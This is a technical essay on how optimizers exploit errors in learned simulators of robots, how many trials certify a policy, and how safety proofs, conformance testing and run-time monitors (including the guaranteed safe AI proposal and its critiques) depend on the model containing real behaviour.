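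Conversely, a small error can reverse a close comparison. In an example based on *Dual-Frontier* (2026), one action succeeds 50 percent of the time and another 49 percent, but the simulator estimates 51 percent for the second. This two-point error is enough to make an optimizer choose the wrong action. Checking that the simulator correctly ranks two actions with very different success rates would not rule out such a reversal.

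A simulator may also agree with the reference on success rates but disagree on how policies fail. In one set of tests in *WorldFailBench*, the learned simulator that agreed best with the reference on success rates had a correlation of 0.60 for overall success, but only 0.46 for planning failures and 0.35 for failures in carrying out the plan. An engineer who used this simulator to decide what to fix could work on the wrong problem.

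### Rankings after further training

A simulator that ranks existing policies well may be less reliable for the policies an optimizer produces next. Ariq and Ahmad took ten policies per task and trained each for 500 more steps against the frozen learned simulator. Afterwards, the order under the simulator differed from the order in the true environment in 30 percent of cases for the runner and 20 percent for the walker. One runner policy's true score fell from 329 to 150, while its predicted score rose from 372 to 373.

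On average, the predicted scores fell by 5 and 17 points, while the true scores fell by 22 and 29. In the usual exploit, the simulated score rises as the real one falls, but here the simulator only underestimated the drop. The "real" environment in this study was itself a conventional simulation.

Small audits on the real system would mostly have missed the problem. With two or four test conditions, the researchers' method detected none of the reversals. With eight, it detected two-thirds of them for the runner and none for the walker. The method uses very cautious confidence limits, so a less strict test would have detected the problem sooner but also produced more false alarms.

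*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect reversals. It calls a simulator exploitable if one policy scores higher than another in the simulator but lower in reality. If a system has finitely many states and actions, and a policy's action probabilities can vary continuously, then any simulator that does not rank all policies exactly as reality does must reverse at least one pair, except in trivial cases where all policies score the same. Unless the simulated and real scores always increase in the same direction, some small change to a policy raises one score and lowers the other, and the policies before and after that change form a reversed pair.

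The theorem doesn't imply that the optimizer will take that step or that the loss will be large. The paper therefore also defines a tolerant version, which ignores small reversals, and derives a time horizon within which larger ones cannot occur.

Agreement can also improve as training goes on. Liu and colleagues replayed actions from their training runs in a conventional simulator to check the rewards. On a scale where 100 is perfect, agreement rose from 70 to 86 after 50 rounds in the aligned simulator, and from 63 to 80 in the unaligned one. The effect of training on a simulator's reliability therefore has to be measured case by case. In *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ask for different evidence for different uses. Correct ranking is central for a simulator used to compare policies, while one used to train them also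 needs tests of how easily an optimizer can exploit it.

### How many real trials are enough

Suppose a policy completes n real trials without a failure. If its true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the probability of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper limit on p is the value at which that probability drops to 5 percent:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Trials without a failure | Upper limit on the failure rate |
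|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

A policy that succeeds in all ten trials could still fail one time in four. For larger numbers of trials, the upper limit on the failure rate is close to 3/n after n trials without a failure. If one trial fails, showing that the failure rate is below 1 percent takes 473 trials instead of 299, and the engineer has to plan for that possibility before starting.

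The trials must also resemble the intended use. Three hundred runs on one dry floor provide little evidence about performance on wet floors, and runs that all start from the same position mostly repeat the same measurement.

Choosing among policies by their results in real trials brings back the selection bias that affects simulated scores. A policy that fails 20 percent of the time has an 11 percent chance of passing ten trials without a failure. If an engineer tests 20 such policies, the chance that at least one passes is 90 percent. The engineer can avoid this bias by picking a policy first and then running fresh trials on it.

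### When each new policy outdates the last test

The main objection to testing during optimization is that each new policy visits different states, so tests of the previous policy no longer apply. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this problem in their own method, where the policy may leave the range of the recordings while the simulator stays frozen.

Trials of an old policy can't certify a new one, even if the two rarely differ. Suppose the old policy has passed 299 trials, and the new one differs from it in only one decision in a thousand. If the robot makes 50 decisions a second, a ten-second run contains 500. If the differences fall at random, the chance of at least one in a run is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or 39 percent. After the first difference, the old trials no longer show how the run will go. They therefore guarantee only that the new policy fails in at most about 40 percent of runs, compared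 with 1 percent for the old policy. The new policy may well be better, but the old trials can't establish that.

The objection is weaker when the tests are used to improve the simulator. A measured slide still shows that the road's friction coefficient is 0.5, whichever policy produced it. Ross and Bagnell keep all earlier data for this reason, and their guarantee allows the visited states to change from round to round because each new policy contributes data from the states it reaches. Mouret and colleagues likewise test new gaits as the population moves, so that their estimate stays accurate near the current population. Old measurements help less when a neural network corrects the simulator, because its corrections may hold only near the recorded states.

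Engineers can therefore use a few real runs per round to expose the simulator's errors and certify only the final policy. Ten rounds of optimization with ten real runs each take 100 runs. The engineers then freeze the policy and test it in 299 fresh trials, for a total of 399 runs. Certifying the policy in every round would take 2,990 runs. If the frozen policy fails one of the final trials and the engineers retrain it, the count of final trials restarts from zero.

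## What a safety proof about a simulated system establishes

A policy that has passed 299 trials may still fail in 1 percent of runs. A proof can rule out failure in every possible run, but only for a model of the system. The result applies to the real system only if the model allows every behavior of the real system.

### Safety in the model and inclusion of the real system

The argument from a model to the real system has this form:

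1. Every behavior that the model allows is safe.
2. Every behavior of the real system is among those that the model allows.
3. Every behavior of the real system is therefore safe.

A behavior here is a complete course of motion, such as a vehicle's position and speed from when it starts braking until it stops. Line 1 is about equations, so a mathematician or a computer program can prove it. Line 2, which we call inclusion, is about the world, so evidence for it must come from measurements. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019), which summarizes a method for proving the safety of computer-controlled machines, states that such a proof covers the machine only to the extent that the model is adequate.

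An ordinary simulator computes one trajectory for each starting state and sequence of commands, and no real machine follows that trajectory exactly. Models meant for safety proofs are therefore usually nondeterministic, meaning they allow a set of outcomes without assigning them probabilities. Halm and Posa's set-valued model of impacts is one example.

### Stopping from 10 m/s

A vehicle travelling at 10 m/s and braking as hard as its tyres allow has a stopping distance of v²/(2μg). Its longest stopping distance in a model therefore depends on the lowest friction coefficient, μ, that the model includes.

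| Friction coefficients the model allows | The vehicle provably stops within |
|---|---|
| 0.8 only | 6.4 m |
| 0.4 to 0.9 | 12.7 m |
| 0.1 to 0.9 | 51 m |
| Every value above zero | no limit |

On ice with μ = 0.1, the real vehicle needs 51 m to stop. After 12.7 m it is still moving at 8.7 m/s. The proofs of the 6.4 m and 12.7 m stopping distances contain no mistakes, but neither model includes an icy road.

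A conservation check does not reveal that the model omits ice, because the simulated stop at μ = 0.8 and the real stop on ice both satisfy the conservation laws, as the sliding block did. These laws allow far more motions than the model does, so showing that a real motion obeys them does not show that the model includes it.

An engineer who allows every motion that obeys the conservation laws, to guarantee that the model includes the real vehicle's behavior, cannot prove any stopping distance from that model. It includes roads with arbitrarily low friction. At μ = 0.001, for example, the vehicle slides for 5 km. The proof needs a lower limit on friction, which conservation laws do not supply.

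A wide range of friction coefficients also gives less protection when an optimizer chooses the speed. Suppose obstacles can appear 12.7 m ahead. The optimizer looks for the highest speed at which the model guarantees a stop for every coefficient from 0.4 to 0.9. It finds 10 m/s, which takes the full 12.7 m to stop from when the coefficient is 0.4. If the road's coefficient is really 0.35, the vehicle hits the obstacle at 3.5 m/s. A driver going 8 m/s would have stopped on the same road after 9.3 m. The optimizer removes any margin that the proof does not require, much as it did with the slender columns.

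### The "guaranteed safe AI" proposal

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose using arguments of this form for AI systems in general. They argue that tests alone cannot justify high confidence in a powerful system, because testers may miss serious failures. Their alternative has three components:

- A world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect its surroundings.
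- A safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier produces a proof, or a bound on the probability of harm, that anyone can audit.

The world model has to be detailed enough to express the specification, but it need not describe everything. It should include a statement of where it applies and how uncertain it is. Most importantly, it should cover every future effect that matters for safety and, where feasible, overapproximate those effects by allowing more than can really happen. This amounts to requiring inclusion. The definition includes no method for achieving it, but the paper discusses several ways to build such models.

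Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety they would provide if they worked. Level 1 is a trained black-box simulator, like the learned simulators of walking robots. Level 3 consists of models of cause and effect that human experts have fully audited. A Level 4 model comes with a formal proof that it is a sound abstraction of the fundamental laws of physics. Even that would leave gaps, and they note that a perfect model of physical dynamics is not enough to determine whether a molecule is toxic, since that also depends on facts about human cells. By the same reasoning, the laws of physics are not enough to determine whether there is ice on the road.

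The proposal allows for an imperfect model by bounding the probability of its errors. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε in each step, a plan that is provably safe for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε = 0.001 and 50 steps per second, this lower bound is 37 percent after 20 seconds. The true probability may be much higher, because many model errors do no harm. But someone has to measure ε, and its value for one policy may not hold for another.

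### Can anyone certify a model of the physical world?

Critics doubt that anyone can supply the world model. Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules, and that a proof about the world would also need detailed data on its starting conditions. One of Dickson's examples is the Perseverance Mars lander, whose guarantee covered the correctness of the onboard program but not the physical process of landing. Zac Hatfield-Dodds similarly objects in a talk, *Formal Verification is Overrated*, that the proposal only moves the problem, because its supporters still have to show that the world model matches the real world closely enough.

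*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, an essay by a co-author of the proposal, concedes that the guarantees are about a model but argues that the model has to be sound, not exact. A model that gives only an upper limit of 50 degrees for a temperature can be right without predicting the temperature, and a proof can rely on that limit. This is a good answer to the demand for complete starting conditions, since the braking proof covers coefficients from 0.4 to 0.9 and doesn't need the road's exact value. Hatfield-Dodds's objection still stands, because someone has to show that the temperature stays below 50 degrees or that the coefficient stays above 0.4.

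The essay also cites a table-tennis robot that Google DeepMind trained entirely in simulation. The hardest part to model was the soft rubber of the bat, which the developers approximated with three extra springs. The robot could beat most human players, which is evidence that a simplified contact model can be useful, but winning most games does not require inclusion. The essay acknowledges that the approximation has no certified error limit and suggests a monitor that switches to a backup controller when real data deviate from the approximation.

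The example of the toxic molecule shows why knowing the fundamental laws governing everyday phenomena is not enough, even if we already know them, as one reader commented on Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. Another reader objects that Dickson attacks a stronger claim than supporters make. Dickson considers proving DNA safe by simulating whole human bodies, whereas the proposal was to check narrower questions. The objection is fair, and it suggests that the approach will work best where few physical facts matter, as in braking.

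Dalrymple and colleagues argue further that if AI systems can reliably carry out complicated, dangerous plans, then sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. But a planner can succeed with a model that is right most of the time, whereas inclusion fails if the real system does even one thing the model doesn't allow. Dalrymple and colleagues also point out, correctly, that every safety strategy rests on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This is useful, but strategies differ in what they assume. Relying on braking trials on a real road, for example, requires assuming that later stops will resemble the tested ones, but it doesn't require a friction law.

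Young goes further in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* and argues that specifying correct behavior through software, data and rules faces fundamental limits in computation, information theory and physical engineering. Limits on what computers can verify in general do not prevent proofs about particular systems, such as the one-line proof about the braking vehicle. For such systems, inclusion is the harder part. Engineers deal with it by widening the model to fit recorded behavior and by checking the real system while it runs.

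### Conformance testing

Conformance testing compares a model with recordings of the real system to see whether the model allows them. Roehm, Oehlerking and colleagues (2016), in *Reachset Conformance Testing of Hybrid Automata*, define a form of inclusion suited to safety proofs. They call the set of all outputs that a system S could show at time t, given the input u, its reachable set, Reachₜ(S, u). A real system R conforms to a model M if

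Reachₜ(R, u) ⊆ Reachₜ(M, u)

for every input and every time. If the model's reachable set contains no unsafe output, the real system's set cannot contain one either, because it lies inside the model's.

This condition is weaker than requiring the model to reproduce every real trajectory. In an example based on one by Roehm and colleagues, the real output swings back and forth between −0.5 and 0.5. The model's output can start anywhere between −1 and 1 and never changes. The model contains none of the real trajectories, yet a proof that its output never exceeds 1 also holds for the real system. A model with the wrong law of motion can therefore support a valid safety proof, even though a simulator that conserves energy perfectly may fail to support one.

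Nobody can compute the reachable set of a real machine, so Roehm and colleagues look for counterexamples. A measurement is a counterexample only if it lies outside the model's reachable set by more than the measurement error. With friction coefficients from 0.4 to 0.9, the model predicts that the vehicle stops after 5.7 to 12.7 m. If the measured distance may be off by 0.5 m, a recorded stop of 13.5 m refutes the model, but one of 13.0 m does not. A search that finds no counterexample makes it more credible that the model's reachable set contains the machine's, but does not prove it.

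### Widening a model to contain the recordings

When a recording refutes a model, engineers can enlarge the set of behaviors the model allows. Lützow and Althoff (2026), in *Reachset-Conformant System Identification*, extended methods for doing this from linear to nonlinear models. A newer method by Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff (2026), in *Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees*, works as follows:

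1. Start with an ordinary model, such as the equation of a pendulum.
2. Add unknown deviations to its starting state, motor torque, motion and sensor readings, and limit each deviation to a range around zero.
3. For every recording, require that some choice of deviations within these ranges makes the model reproduce it.
4. Find the ranges that meet all these requirements while keeping the model's reachable sets as small as possible.

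Step 4 is a linear program, a type of optimization problem that computers solve efficiently, and in the tests it usually took seconds. For nonlinear models, the method adds a further allowance for the error of approximating them by linear ones.

In one test, a simulated pendulum stood in for the real system and was 5 percent longer than the pendulum in the model. The method widens the model's ranges until they cover the error, rather than correcting the length. After fitting 200 recordings of half a second each, the model reproduced about 98 percent of new ones. The researchers got a similar figure using measurements from a KUKA industrial robot, in sequences of five readings a tenth of a second apart.

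The widened model of the pendulum can shift the angle directly, without a force, so it allows motions that would fail a conservation check. These extra motions make the model a poor description of a pendulum, but they do not weaken a safety proof, because they can only make the proof harder to obtain.

Keeping the basic model fixed can make the ranges wider than necessary. *Efficiently Obtaining Reachset Conformance for the Formal Analysis of Robotic Contact Tasks* (2024) instead adjusts the model's parameters together with the ranges, so a better parameter value can remove part of the mismatch.

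### How much unseen behavior the model covers

A model that contains every recording may still exclude the next one. Lützow and colleagues limit this risk with a formula from statistics. Let n be the number of recordings and d the number of adjustable ranges. The model then allows a new test run with a probability of at least 1 − ε, and the confidence in this statement is at least

1 − Σ C(n, i) εⁱ (1 − ε)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = 0 to d − 1

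where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i of the n recordings. The pendulum model has five adjustable ranges. With 500 recordings, it covers at least 95 percent of new runs, and the chance that this statement is wrong is less than one in a million. Raising the coverage to 98 percent at the same confidence takes about 1,160 recordings. If d is 1, the formula reduces to the earlier rule for trials without a failure.

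A proof about the widened model now shows that at least 95 percent of new real runs are safe, rather than all of them, provided they come from the same source as the recordings. Lützow and colleagues state that the guarantee does not hold under changed operating conditions.

Suppose an engineer set the range of 0.4 to 0.9 by taking the lowest and highest coefficients from 200 recorded stops. Because the range has two adjustable ends, it covers on average at least 1 − 2/201, or 99 percent, of further stops from the same source. If none of the recorded stops were on ice, the range covers no stops on ice, but the formula still gives 99 percent.

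An optimizer creates the same problem even when the weather doesn't change. Its new policies visit different states from those in the recordings, so the coverage measured on the recordings doesn't limit how often those policies reach states outside the model.

Engineers can respond by looking for the model's weak points themselves. Roehm and colleagues select tests that reach different parts of the model's reachable set. Rausch and Oehlerking (2018), in *Report on Conformance Testing in the Development Process*, generate tests with Bayesian optimization, which BayRn also used to tune its randomization ranges. Such tests are more likely to expose an error than recordings of ordinary driving. However, as Lützow and colleagues note, the statistical guarantee then covers runs designed in the same way, not normal operation. To get a guarantee for normal operation as well, an engineer needs a separate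 set of recordings from the finished policy.

### Checking the model while the system runs

Run-time monitors check at each step whether the real system fits the model, so this need not be proved in advance for every possible run. *ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) presents a method that automatically derives such monitors from a verified model and proves them correct. Mitsch and Platzer write that the verified properties hold if the real system fits the model, and that otherwise "all bets are off".

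The running example is a water tank whose level x must stay between 0 and a maximum m. A controller measures the level and sets the flow f at least once every ε seconds. The model allows any flow between −1 and (m − x)/ε. Even if the highest allowed flow continues for the full ε seconds, the level rises by m − x, to exactly m, so the modelled tank never overflows.

The monitor compares two successive readings, x and x⁺, taken a time t apart, and requires

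−1 ≤ f ≤ (m − x)/ε,  x⁺ = x + f·t,  0 ≤ t ≤ ε,  x ≥ 0,  x⁺ ≥ 0

Suppose a 10-litre tank holds 9.5 litres and ε is 1 second. A flow of 0.4 litres per second is allowed, and after a second the tank should hold 9.9 litres. If the sensor reads 9.98 litres, something is happening that the model doesn't include, perhaps a leaking valve. A monitor that checked only whether the level was below 10 litres would have detected nothing until the tank overflowed.

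Mitsch and Platzer prove that if every pair of readings so far has passed the check, the system is in a safe state now. Each pass means the model allows that step, so the steps together form a run the model allows, and the original proof covers all such runs. Real sensors are never exact, so in practice the model has to include some measurement error and disturbance, and the safety proof has to hold for this wider model. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) extends the method to systems whose sensors measure only part of the state.

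The theorem covers only the present state, so the system may already be unsafe by the time two readings disagree with the model. ModelPlex therefore adds two checks before a command takes effect. A controller monitor tests whether the verified model allows the command, and replaces it with a safe one if not. A prediction monitor tests whether the command could lead to an unsafe state if the real system deviated from the model by up to a chosen limit. That limit is again an assumption about the world. Mitsch and Platzer state that no safety guarantee is possible without it, because the system could otherwise do anything between two readings.

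*VeriPhy* (Bohrer, Tan and colleagues, 2018) extended the chain of proofs from the model to the program that runs on the machine, and tested the result on ordinary robot hardware. The proofs do not establish that the physical model is faithful, which the monitors check during operation.

### A monitor on an icy road

The braking example shows that detecting a model error may not prevent a collision if the fallback is inadequate. Suppose the verified model allows friction coefficients from 0.4 to 0.9, and the vehicle starts to brake at 10 m/s, 15 m from an obstacle. Under the model, it should lose at least 0.39 m/s in the first tenth of a second. On ice it loses only 0.10 m/s, so a monitor with an accurate speed sensor detects the error almost at once. By then the vehicle needs another 50 m to stop, and the obstacle is 14 m away. It hits the obstacle at 8.4 m/s because the only fallback is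 to brake, which it is already doing.

The monitor could not have detected the ice earlier, because driving straight ahead at constant speed takes very little friction. A brief brake test would reveal the ice in time, but only if it involved braking hard enough to need more friction than ice can provide.

Alternatively, the engineer can include ice in the deviations that the prediction monitor considers. The monitor will then limit the vehicle to 5.4 m/s whenever an obstacle might be 15 m ahead, on dry roads as well as icy ones. The essay defending guaranteed safe AI describes a similar design, in which an advanced controller may act only while a simpler backup controller could still return the system to safety. The proof that the backup can return it to safety also relies on a model, and in this vehicle both controllers depend on the same tyres.

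When an optimizer produces the policy, a monitor has one advantage over a fixed set of recordings: it checks the model in the states the new policy reaches. A model monitor never triggers during training inside the verified model, however badly that model describes reality. On hardware, it may trigger often if the policy exploits a model error. Mitsch and Platzer regard frequent violations as a sign that the model needs revision, so engineers can use the monitor's records to decide which measurements to make next.
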